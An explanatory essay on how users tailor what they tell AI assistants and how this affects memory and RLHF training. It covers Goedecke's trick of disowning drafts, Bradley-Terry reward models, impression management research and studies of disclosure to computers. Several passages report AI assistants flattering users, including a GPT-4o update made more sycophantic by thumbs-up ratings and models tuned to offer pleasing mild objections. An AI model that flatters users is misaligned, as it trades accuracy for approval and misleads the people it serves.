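# How users present themselves to AI assistants, and what assistants can learn about their preferences

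## What strategic self-disclosure is, and how assistants learn from users

Strategic self-disclosure means choosing what to reveal, withhold or invent about oneself in order to change how the listener responds. People do this with each other, and some do it with AI assistants. A layman might claim to be a doctor because he expects a more detailed answer, or a job applicant might ask for help with a cover letter without mentioning a year of unemployment. The company that runs an assistant such as ChatGPT also uses what people type, and how they rate the replies, to work out what they want. Researchers call this preference inference, and it gets harder when people have tailored what they say about themselves to get a particular response.

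In April 2025 the blogger Sean Goedecke, in *When you should lie to the language model*, advised anyone who wants honest criticism of a draft to tell the model that somebody else wrote it. He wanted to avoid sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user at the expense of accuracy. His own prompt includes the words "I did not write this blog post, I'm reviewing it for somebody else" and invites as much criticism as accuracy requires. He had already tried a standing instruction to be critical and not to worry about giving offence, but the model gave just enough criticism to satisfy the request. When he said the draft was someone else's, the model dropped its opening praise and devoted the whole reply to detailed faults. This is one writer's experience with the models of about 2024 and early 2025, and controlled tests are needed to establish whether models in general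 flatter the owner of a draft.

In a footnote, Goedecke adds that he ran the post through o3, an OpenAI model, in "incognito mode". Some assistants have a memory, which stores facts about a user for use in later conversations, and he feared that a model with this post in its memory would detect his trick the next time. He was therefore already considering both the current conversation and what the assistant might remember from it. He did not mention that what he typed could also end up in the data OpenAI uses to train later models.

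### Four kinds of strategic disclosure

Goedecke's claim was false, but plenty of strategic disclosure is truthful. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people who use assistants, participants usually told the assistant what they needed, and sometimes gave a diagnosis as shorthand for the need. One participant with muscular dystrophy explained the condition fully while building a diet plan. A blind participant used to mention being blind when asking which container was the garlic salt, but has found that less necessary as the assistants improved. Everything these participants told the assistant was true, but they chose what to share to suit the task.

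Other people withhold a fact because they expect it to make the reply worse. Most of the autistic participants in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) said they would tell a model about their autism when asking for advice about other people. One would not, because they thought the model might "rephrase" its answer. Silence is strategic only when the person expects speaking to make a difference. A participant in the disability study had never mentioned a hearing loss, partly for privacy and partly because typed conversation gave them no reason to, and the second reason is not strategic.

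Exaggeration lies somewhere between selecting facts and inventing them. For example, a hobbyist with six months of Python might type "I'm an experienced developer" so that the model will skip the basics. The claim indicates fairly well what kind of answer the hobbyist wants, but it overstates their skill.

Goedecke's borrowed draft and the layman's medical degree are outright false disclosures. People also make false statements for reasons other than getting a different answer. Four participants in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, gave fake names so that nobody could trace the conversations back to them. They wanted to protect themselves from the company and from data leaks and were not particularly trying to change the answers, so the definition above does not cover them. Their fake names still end up in the same records as strategic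 disclosures.

An assistant that takes users at their word will make a different mistake with each kind of strategic self-disclosure. Selective truth misleads it only if it treats everything unmentioned as absent. When users exaggerate a preference, the assistant infers the right direction but overestimates the strength. A false claim may be entirely wrong, but later evidence can contradict it, whereas a withheld fact leaves no statement to correct.

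None of this covers people who are mistaken about themselves, and such mistakes are common. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people choose between pieces of text, secretly swapped some of their choices, and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research into related failures. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They also use the same word differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another.

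A rough way to tell error from strategy is to ask whether the person would still make the statement if it could not affect the reply. A mistaken person would, but Goedecke would have no reason to. The difference affects what an assistant can learn, since a strategic speaker usually knows the truth, while a person with no settled preference has none to find. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to catch weak preferences by checking whether people answer consistently across time and wordings. That should help with error but will probably do little against strategy, because a person can keep up a pretence consistently.

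### The conversation, the memory and the training data

An assistant can learn from a user's self-description in three ways. The most direct is through the current conversation. A model generates each reply from the text so far, so a claim about the user is part of the input. The model itself doesn't change, so unless the system stores the claim, it has no effect after the conversation ends. Other clues in the text can also outweigh it. Goedecke found that a model will assume any pasted draft is the user's own unless the user is very explicit that it isn't. In a later post, *Advanced AI sycophancy*, he suspects that newer models gauge a user's abilities during the conversation and then offer mild objections that a clever person will enjoy refuting. If he is right, disowning a draft removes only one of the cues that invite flattery.

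Stored memory carries a user's self-description into later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can use. The purpose is personalisation, which means adapting responses to what the system knows or infers about a user.

The least direct way assistants learn from users is through training, which changes the model that everybody uses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out. Even after opting out, a user who rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down may have the entire conversation used for training. A rating of the tenth reply can therefore include what the user wrote about himself in the first message.

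### How ratings become a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards responses that people rate or rank higher. Developers use it after the initial training on large amounts of text, along with having the model imitate good example answers and practise on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits this kind of preference training mainly with shaping a model's style and teaching it human preferences that are hard to quantify.

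Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, and first collect comparisons between responses. A labeler, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One response briskly recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking, while the other begins with sympathy and suggests a single run-through. Neither is objectively correct, so developers have to ask people which they prefer.

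From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. It reads a prompt and a response together and returns one number, the reward. To connect these numbers with choices, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the two responses, and r(x, A) for the reward that A gets as an answer to x. Then:

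P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. With no gap, each response wins 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), so the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. With a gap of 2, it wins about 88% of the time.

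In training, developers start from the choices labelers made and adjust the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If one response scores 1 higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.31 when the labeler picks it and about 1.31 when the labeler picks the other. In the second case, the next adjustment raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's.

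The assistant itself, called the policy, is trained last. It responds to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The training also penalises the policy for drifting too far from where it started. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal outcome, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose the starting model chooses equally often between two responses whose rewards differ by 1. The trained model writes the favoured response 73% of the time if β is 1, and about 95% of the time if β is 3. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among labelers into a nearly fixed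 habit in the model.

The Bradley-Terry formula includes a prompt, two responses and random noise, but no term for the rater's reasons. Developers who use it therefore assume that a choice reflects only how much the rater likes the responses, an assumption that has drawn a good deal of criticism. Ghafouri and colleagues break it into three parts: the rater has to hold a preference, the task has to capture it, and pooling has to recover the truth when raters disagree. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, lists what goes into the single number, including tone, length, the rater's culture and the interface. It also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choosing a thing and preferring it are different.

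Strategic self-disclosure causes problems in another part of the formula, the prompt x. A reward model learns how good a response is for a given prompt, and the prompt includes whatever users have said about themselves. If what they said is false, even a sincere rating is attached to the wrong circumstances.

### What "somebody else's draft" would teach

Suppose that Goedecke pastes in a post of his own, says he is reviewing it for somebody else, gets a page of hard criticism, likes it and clicks thumbs up. (The click is an addition; his post mentions no ratings.)

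Within the conversation, the model is wrong about who he is, but it has an accurate picture of what he wants because he asked for severe criticism and meant it. The mistake does little harm, though the model may suggest that he check with the author what the third paragraph means.

The pretence can cause problems if the assistant has memory. The assistant might store a note that this user edits other people's blog posts, and next month it might offer him advice on breaking bad news to a writer. Its memory might also already include the fact that he writes the blog, which would give the pretence away. The present counterpart of his incognito mode is ChatGPT's temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no memories and stays out of training unless the user saves it, but in its personalised form it can still read existing memories. Either form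 would keep the pretence out of later conversations, but only the unpersonalised form would also keep earlier conversations from giving it away.

If authors who want harsh criticism present their drafts as someone else's, their preference would appear in the training data as a reviewer's. The people who still present drafts as their own would include fewer who want bluntness, because some of those have learned to pretend. A reward model trained on both groups could learn to score praise higher for authors and harsh criticism higher for reviewers. This would reinforce the pattern that led authors to pretend, and make the assistant less candid with people who say the work is theirs.

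This is a deduction from how reward models work, and the size of the effect depends on how many people pretend. When Wu deliberately corrupted labels, between a sixth and a third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. On that evidence, rare pretence would have little effect across a whole dataset, though it might still make up a large share of the conversations about drafts. Wu also found that the usual accuracy score for reward models barely changed as more labels were corrupted, so developers who watched only that score could miss the damage.

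Having someone other than the user rate the responses might not help. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. A separate labeler would have no personal pride in the draft, but would see only the prompt, which says the user is just a reviewer, and would judge the criticism on that basis.

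Feedback from ordinary users has already helped make a widely used model more sycophantic. Less than a day after Goedecke published his advice, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was more sycophantic than the version he had complained about. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

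### One user's profile and everybody's model

A mistaken note in Goedecke's memory profile would mostly inconvenience Goedecke. He and the company want much the same thing from the profile, an assistant that suits him, so he has every reason to correct it. Some users, however, evidently prefer a kind profile to an accurate one. *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, another of Goedecke's posts, quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the first launch of a memory feature. The team had meant to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid them after users took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Parakhin gives this sensitivity as the reason for the heavily flattering training that followed. Even so, one user improving his own profile doesn't make anyone else's worse.

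Pooled training has no such separation. Halpern and colleagues describe standard RLHF as combining many people's judgments into one reward, treating the raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. In the earlier example of the panicking speaker, if 60% of labelers prefer the sympathetic response and 40% the brisk one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of about 0.41. If the starting model wrote both equally often, training with β at 3 yields a model that writes the sympathetic response about 77% of the time for everyone, including those who prefer the brisk one. Each labeler in that minority would gain if the reward model overestimated how strong or common their preference is. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how labelers with different preferences compete to influence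 a shared model and may misreport those preferences to do so.

A user who clicks thumbs up to teach their own ChatGPT something may also be helping to train the model everyone uses. When the relevant setting is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models.

### Four views and three questions

Four lines of research lead to different expectations about what people in Goedecke's position will do. Survey researchers have long found that people describe themselves differently to different audiences. They call this impression management when it is deliberate, and use the term social desirability bias for the tendency to over-report what others approve of. By contrast, studies of disclosure to computers suggest that people are franker with machines because no person is there to judge them. Work on recommender systems describes users who adjust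 the signals they give to help the system serve them, which is called strategization. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape what people report, treats feedback as a kind of vote that people may have reason to misreport. Researchers in this field look for strategyproof procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether what users say about themselves changes the answers they get, because if it doesn't, they gain nothing by pretending. The second is whether assistants keep those statements and learn from them, or lose them when the conversation ends. The third and hardest is whether anyone can recover true preferences from adjusted reports. A user who adjusts signals to get better service leaves clues to what he wants, as Goedecke did when he asked for severity under a false name,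 but a labeler who misreports to outvote others has a strong incentive to hide what he really prefers.

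## The view that people adjust their accounts of themselves to the audience

A long tradition in sociology and psychology holds that what people say about themselves depends on who is listening. People shade the truth for employers, doctors, landlords and in-laws, depending on what they expect each of them to do with it. On this view, a writer who tells ChatGPT that his draft belongs to somebody else is doing the same thing, because the model's response matters to him too. Developers who take users' self-descriptions at face value would be repeating a mistake that survey researchers have spent about seventy years trying to correct.

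### Wanting to make an impression, and choosing which one

The classic statement of this view is *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1959). When a person joins a group, Goffman argued, the others want to know his social standing, his competence, whether they can trust him and what he thinks of them. They usually have practical reasons, such as working out what he will expect of them and what they can expect of him. If they are going to act on what they learn, he has good reason to influence it.

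People can't fully control the impression they make. SuperSummary's study guide *The Presentation Of Self In Everyday Life* includes a passage from the book that distinguishes the expression a person "gives", chiefly in words, from the one he "gives off" through any behaviour that others can treat as a symptom of what he is like. Someone typing to an assistant gives off a good deal through his spelling, his vocabulary and the things he doesn't need to ask. A layman who claims to be a doctor undermines that claim if he then asks what hypertension means.

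Goffman compared social life to the theatre, with people performing differently for different audiences and dropping the performance in a "back region" out of the audience's sight. More radically, he saw the self as a social process rather than a fixed thing inside a person, according to Simply Psychology's *Impression Management*. If so, a user who is brisk with an assistant at work and tearful with it at midnight may have no single underlying character for the assistant to discover. Most later researchers instead assume that there is a truth about the person, and study when and why people depart from it.

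*Impression Management* (Leary and Kowalski, 1990) reviewed the experiments done in the thirty years after Goffman and found that researchers often failed to distinguish how much a person wants to control the impression he makes from which impression he tries to give. In a job interview, the interviewer's power to hire makes the applicant more eager to impress, while the interviewer's copy of the applicant's exam results limits what he can claim.

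According to one review, people care more about the impression they make when it affects something they want, when they want that thing badly, and when they think others don't see them as they want to be seen. They also take more trouble over it when they act in public, depend on the listener, expect to meet the listener again, or want something scarce. For example, job applicants flatter an interviewer more as competition for the job grows.

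People adjust their accounts of themselves partly to suit what the listener seems to value, and will even describe themselves unfavourably if they expect a powerful listener to like that. They usually do this by choosing among true facts, which is why Leary and Kowalski call the behaviour "tactical, but not necessarily deceptive". Most people think lying is wrong, and most also doubt that they could convincingly present an image far from how they see themselves. In one experiment that Leary and Kowalski describe, the psychologist Barry Schlenker gave people made-up scores for social sensitivity. Those who thought others had seen their scores described themselves consistently with them, while those who thought the scores were private described themselves favourably whatever they had scored.

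People who want to seem like something they are not apparently prefer leaving out awkward facts to saying anything false. The evidence is a single study from 1988, but the finding matters for assistants because an omission is harder to correct than a lie.

Self-presentation also involves trial and error. People notice how others respond to the impression they give and change it if it fails, so a man whose jokes get no laughs may try sincerity instead. An assistant makes this unusually easy. Within two minutes, a user can ask the same question as a beginner, a student and a professional and keep the answer he likes best, having given three incompatible descriptions of himself.

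### Posing and honest self-flattery

Some people give flattering descriptions of themselves because they believe them. In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable answering into impression management, aimed at other people, and self-deception, an honestly held but overly positive view of oneself. Leary and Kowalski use "impression management" slightly more broadly, to include habits such as tucking in one's shirt on the way into the boss's office. Paulhus's narrower sense, which covers only deliberate behavior, is more useful for studying what people tell assistants.

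A questionnaire that grew out of his work, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has 40 items covering both tendencies. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives a sample item for each. "I am a completely rational person" measures self-deception, since nobody is completely rational but a person who agrees strongly may well believe it. The item for impression management is "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke." Nearly everyone does, so a person who denies it probably knows the denial is false.

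Only impression management should change with the audience. Someone who sincerely thinks he is completely rational will say so both to his employer and on an anonymous form, while someone who is posing has a reason to do so only where others will see it. Paulhus tested this by comparing how 100 people scored on such scales when they answered anonymously and when they answered publicly. Scores rose most in public on the scales most closely linked to impression management. He recommended that researchers correct personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception, presumably because a person's rosy view of himself is part of his personality.

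He later expanded the scheme. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, versions since 2002 also distinguish between exaggerating "agentic" qualities, roughly ability and strength, and "communal" ones, roughly goodness towards others. People may do either with or without knowing it.

Developers can test for tailoring by comparing how a user describes himself in a temporary chat and in one that the assistant will remember. If the descriptions differ and the task is otherwise the same, he is probably tailoring at least one of them. If they match, the test is inconclusive, because he may be honest, mistaken, or posing in both chats.

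### Checking answers against records

To measure how much people misreport, researchers need evidence other than their answers. In *A Medical Record Linkage Analysis of Abortion Underreporting*, Udry, Gaughan and colleagues compared the medical records of 104 American women, aged 27 to 30 in 1990–91, with the women's own reports of their abortions, and found that 19% had left out one or more. Errors can be larger on other topics. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite findings that 30–70% of people whose drug use was confirmed by clinical tests under-reported it, and that early American election surveys overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points.

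Blair and colleagues take the drug figure from *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review by Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan (2007). Tourangeau and Yan concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and "largely situational", depending on whether a person has anything embarrassing to report and on how researchers run the survey. They describe it as a more or less motivated process in which people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. In later slides titled *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Yan (2016) writes that people edit after they have remembered the facts and formed an answer but before they give it, and that they sometimes do so automatically. They edit more when they have something to hide, when they stand to lose more and when other people are in the room.

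A mismatch between someone's answer and the records doesn't prove that they edited the answer, because people also forget things and misread questions. Random assignment helps to separate these causes. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer potentially sensitive questions through a live telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, then compared the answers with records. Graduates admitted more on the web than to the interviewer, and did so more accurately, with the automated telephone in between. Because assignment was random, bad memories should have been equally common in all three groups. The difference therefore points to something about the situation, most obviously the presence of a live interviewer.

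People also adjust their answers to hints about what is normal. Yan cites an experiment by Tourangeau and Smith that asked people how many sexual partners they had had in the previous five years. When the answer options ran from 0 to "5 and more", the average was 2.62. With no options, the average was 3.12, and when the options went up to "100 and more", it was 5.33. Some of the gap arises because a list that stops at five can't record higher numbers, but the long list also produced much higher answers than the open question did. An assistant could influence users in a similar way by offering them ready-made answers about themselves.

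Self-descriptions can still be informative despite misreporting on this scale. Blair and colleagues gathered three decades of studies that compared direct questions with an indirect method that hides each person's answer. They found that misreporting usually has a modest effect on a survey's overall results, typically biasing them by less than 10 percentage points. People over-reported support for authoritarian governments, but questions about prejudice showed almost no bias.

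A survey's total can have a small error even when a large share of the people with a trait deny it, as a formula from Blair and colleagues shows. When people hide a trait, the error in the total equals the share of people who have the trait multiplied by the share of those people who deny it. Suppose 10% of a population use a drug and half of them deny it. The survey's estimate is 5%, only five points too low, even though half the users gave false answers. The same calculation applies to over-reporting among people who lack the trait. If 60% of people voted and 30% of the rest claim that they did, the survey overstates turnout by 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points.

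Rare false statements may hardly change training data pooled from many users. But an assistant's memory profile describes one person, and if that person has something to hide, the relevant rate of false statements is the higher one found among such people.

Blair and colleagues also set out when to expect this kind of bias. The respondent must have an audience in mind, which may be a person, an organisation or himself, and must believe that this audience can learn his answer, at least roughly. He must also have an idea of which answer it prefers and expect some bad consequence if he gives another. If any of these conditions is missing, the bias should vanish. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of racial attitude surveys, starts from a similar claim, that bias requires a strong wish for approval, a lack of privacy and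 clear beliefs about which answers are desirable. On both accounts, a person who doesn't know what his listener wants to hear has no particular reason to distort his answer.

### When the listener is an AI

People have ideas about what answers an AI will favor. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) predicted that people would expect an AI assessor to give more weight to logic than to feeling, and would describe themselves accordingly. They tested this shift, which they call the AI assessment effect, in twelve studies with 13,342 participants.

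Equalture, a company that sells game-based recruitment tests, had not told job candidates who or what would assess them. When researchers surveyed 1,421 of these candidates, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm would assess them also reported adjusting their behaviour more. However, the correlation was only 0.12, and it can't show that the suspicion caused the adjustment.

The experiments by Goergen and colleagues address cause more directly. Participants learned that either an AI (in some studies, an "algorithm") or a person would assess them, and then described how they approach tasks. In the earlier experiments, they rated themselves on scales. In the later ones, they applied to join a research pool and ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them. The researchers had checked beforehand that people found the two sets about equally favourable.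 The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to between 10, when all four come first, and 26, when all four come last.

| Participants | Measure | Human assessor | AI assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 278 freelancers applying for an event-planning job | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.02 | 4.41 | d = 0.25 |
| 513 people imagining a college application | Agreement with analytical statements, 1 to 7 | 5.59 | 6.00 | d = 0.44 |
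| The same 513 | Agreement with intuitive statements, 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 4.20 | d = −0.43 |
| 1,166 people from a representative US sample, imagining a job application | Scale from 1 (analytical) to 7 (intuitive) | 3.00 | 2.54 | d = −0.30 |
| 1,138 people in a two-part survey (first part) | Agreement with analytical statements, 1 to 7 | 5.60 | 5.85 | d = 0.26 |
| 1,789 applicants to a research pool | Rank total, lower is more analytical | 18 | 16 | r = 0.11 |
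| 2,321 applicants, same task | Rank total | 20 | 18 | r = 0.10 |
| 2,370 applicants, same task | Rank total | 20 | 19 | r = 0.06 |
| 2,330 applicants, same task | Rank total | 20 | 18 | r = 0.15 |

Some of these samples include a third group, which the table leaves out. Scores in the ranking studies are medians, and the others are averages. The effect size d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.44 means that a random person facing the AI will score as more analytical than a random person facing the human about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effects in the ranking studies, where the stakes were real, are even smaller by the usual conventions. Four further replications, with 1,424 participants in total, gave values of d from 0.22 to 0.72.

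The effect is modest but consistent. The freelancer study is the weakest evidence because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the hiring platform. They also told applicants to describe themselves so as "to convince" the assessor, which is close to asking them to tailor their answers. The ranking studies are better evidence because participants were competing for something real and had to rank one good trait lower to rank another higher.

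The two-part survey also had a group who described themselves with no mention of assessment. Their average on the analytical scale was 5.42, against 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. People departed from their everyday descriptions for both audiences, but more than twice as far for the AI. When people from the unassessed group came back at least four days later and faced an AI, their average rose from 5.39 to 5.87. These results count against the view that people are more candid with machines in general, since they were less candid with an AI that had power over the outcome than with a person.

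Shifts of this size could change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues considered a hypothetical employer who accepts only candidates averaging above 6 on the analytical scale. With this cut-off, 27% of participants would have passed under AI assessment but failed under human assessment. Other cut-offs gave a similar pattern.

In the representative sample, the effect did not differ significantly with people's knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it or everyday use of it, but it was stronger among younger people and faded out at around age 62.

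### Changing what people believe the AI wants

The researchers had good reason to suspect that beliefs about AI caused the change in how people described themselves. In the college experiment, participants thought the AI put much more weight on analytical qualities than a human assessor would, rating that weight 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human on a seven-point scale. A statistical analysis attributed 0.30 points of the 0.41-point rise in analytical self-description to this belief. But people who hold the belief may also differ in other ways, so the researchers then changed the belief to test its effect.

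In one experiment, a third group learned that an algorithm would assess them and then had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong. The instructions never mentioned logic or emotion. This group's median rank total was 20 (a lower total is more analytical), the same as for people facing a human, while the ordinary AI group's was 18. In another experiment, participants read the blunter statement that it is a "misjudgment" to think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, and were asked to write down why it might be able to. That group scored 21, slightly less analytical than people facing a human (20) and clearly less analytical than the ordinary AI group (19).

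These are the most informative results in the series, because the assessor stayed the same and only the participants' beliefs about it changed. One flaw is uneven dropout. In the first experiment, 196 people dropped out of the group with the extra writing task, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, and the second experiment had a similar imbalance. People willing to write a short reflection may differ from those who quit. Still, it is unlikely that those who stayed were more intuitive by just enough to cancel the effect in one experiment and reverse it in the other.

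The effect was weaker, but still present, when a human was also involved. Participants who were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision had a median of 19, compared with 18 in the AI group and 20 in the human group.

Other ratings in the two-part survey suggest that people were trying to fit a particular judge rather than look good in every respect. People facing an AI rated themselves lower than people facing a human did on creativity, risk-taking, ethical and social considerations, and even effort, though hardly anyone thinks it admirable to try less hard. The researchers included these measures only for exploration. "We become what we believe AI wants to see," de Bellis says in *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's announcement of the study. Participants adjusted their answers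 based on belief, since they had no information about what the assessor rewarded.

### From applicants to people who want help

In all of these experiments, someone or something was going to judge the participants, whereas most people who open an assistant want help. A job applicant who exaggerates his analytical side may get the job, and much of the harm may fall on his employer. A tenant who asks an assistant to explain a lease isn't competing for a place, and a misleading self-description can hurt him immediately. If he says he is a solicitor, he may get an explanation he can't follow.

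The conditions that Leary and Kowalski list are mostly weaker here too. The tenant depends on the assistant only slightly, since he can start a new conversation or try a competitor's assistant. Good answers are not scarce as jobs are, and the conversation feels private. Memory is the exception, because it means the tenant will deal with the same listener again. This suggests that people would manage their image more carefully with an assistant that remembers them, though none of these studies tested that.

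It is also unclear who the audience is. By the standard of Blair and colleagues, a user must have someone in mind, who might be the assistant itself, staff at the company, an employer who pays for the account, or a husband who shares the laptop. The people who gave their AI companions fake names were thinking about the company and about leaks. Survey research on third parties probably applies to cases like these with little change, since an embarrassing fact is no less embarrassing when it is typed into a chat window.

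When the audience is the assistant itself, shame matters less, and users mainly risk a refusal, a lecture or a thinner reply. Survey researchers' best guide to the direction of the error is that people usually overstate what others approve of, so flattering answers deserve more suspicion. That guide doesn't work for assistants, because an unflattering self-description may get the user a more useful reply. An expert who wants a plain explanation can pose as a beginner, and Goedecke gave up the credit for his own work to get harsher criticism of it. A developer who simply discounted boasts would miss both cases.

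Neither the size nor the content of the AI assessment effect carries over to AI assistants. Someone asking for a soup recipe has little reason to stress their analytical ability. The link between what people believe about their audience and how they describe themselves is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that the speaker cares about the listener's response and has a theory about what produces a good one. Users do have such theories, and a layman who claims to be a doctor is acting on one. His claim is evidence of what he thinks gets a good response from the model, as well as of the detail he wants. If he is wrong about the model, the claim gains him nothing but still leaves a false statement in the company's records.

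Some users are in nearly the same position as applicants, because they ask the assistant to mark an essay, assess a business plan or say who was right in a quarrel. The assistant's verdict can raise or lower their opinion of themselves, and concern for self-esteem is one of the motives that Leary and Kowalski describe. A man who wants to hear that he was right in a quarrel with his sister will probably leave out what he said just before she hung up, so his account is least reliable where a flattering reply would do the most harm.

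Paid labelers resemble applicants even more closely. They depend on the company for work, and they may know that it compares their ratings with those of other labelers or with its own guidelines. They then have strong reason to pick the response they think the company wants, regardless of their own preference. Goergen and colleagues did not study labelers, but if the same process affects them, a company that pays for ratings because it distrusts its users' feedback will partly measure how well its labelers guess what it wants.

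## The view that people are franker with machines

Research on how people behave with computers suggests a more hopeful view, that people are franker with machines. A machine won't think less of them or gossip about them, so they have less reason to keep up appearances. If that is right, conversations with AI assistants should reveal what people want better than interviews do, and developers could take most self-descriptions at face value.

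*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) says the idea is about as old as using computers to communicate. In an early application, psychiatric interviews, researchers reported that patients liked answering a computer and answered it honestly. The paper suggests that people at a screen may forget that they have an audience, feel safe from criticism, or have the impression that their answers "disappear" into the machine. Some of these are mistakes, since the answers go into a file that somebody will read. People who are frank because of such a mistake may become less frank when they are told where the data goes.

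### Four reviews that seem to disagree

Most tests of the idea compare people's answers to the same questionnaire on a computer and in an older format. Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies, reach different conclusions.

Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more on computers. *A Meta-Analytic Study of Social Desirability Distortion* (1999), which they wrote with Wendy Richman and Fritz Drasgow, pooled 673 effects from 61 studies and found almost no difference between computers and paper. Dodou and de Winter also found no difference in *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (2014). But *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (2014), by Gnambs and Kaspar, pooled 460 effects from 125,672 people and found that they admitted more sensitive behaviors on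 a computer.

| Review | Computer compared with | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisband and Kiesler | Face-to-face interview | Personal or undesirable information | More on computer, d = 0.62 |
| Weisband and Kiesler | Paper | Personal or undesirable information | More on computer, d = 0.20 |
| Richman and colleagues | Paper | Mainly personality and social desirability scales | Near zero |
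| Dodou and de Winter | Paper | Social desirability scales | No difference |
| Gnambs and Kaspar | Paper | Specific undesirable behaviour | 19% more admissions on computer |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared and what they counted. The largest effect (d = 0.62) comes from studies in which a computer replaced a human interviewer. With an effect that size, a random person using the computer would disclose more than a random person facing the interviewer about 67% of the time. The figure is 56% when the computer replaces a paper form, because the form has already removed the interviewer.

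The reviews also covered different kinds of question. Social desirability scales, with items like the one about dirty jokes, measure a general tendency to present oneself favourably. Gnambs and Kaspar instead collected answers about specific conduct and experiences, including drug use, sex, shoplifting, abuse and suicide attempts. Someone may deny in both formats that they laugh at dirty jokes, because little is at stake, and still find it easier to admit to using cocaine when answering on a computer. High scores on the scales also come partly from people sincerely overrating themselves, which shouldn't vary with the format. The scales can therefore show no difference even if people admit to more sensitive behaviour on computers.

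Gnambs and Kaspar divided the share of people who reported a behaviour on a computer by the share who reported it on paper. The average ratio was 1.19, so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% do on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. For delinquency (1.14) and for abuse and suicide attempts (1.07), the increase was too small to rule out chance. In the American samples, the ratio was higher for more sensitive questions. The predicted ratio was 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people in groups. People usually talk to an assistant alone, and often about sensitive matters, so both findings favour the view that they will be frank with it.

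This evidence applies less well to assistants in other respects. Gnambs and Kaspar left out every study in which respondents could be identified, because earlier research suggested that computers make people franker only in anonymous surveys. Someone who logs in to ChatGPT with an email address and pays by card is not anonymous. Participants also tended to be young, with a median age of 19.

The effect has also changed over time. In Weisband and Kiesler's data, it shrank from a d of 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to much less in the early 1990s. They thought people might be getting used to computers, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults did. Gnambs and Kaspar estimate that their ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000 and was back at 1.19 by 2005. They suggest that computers lost their novelty and that web surveys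 then restored some of it. If so, some of today's frankness with chatbots may be temporary.

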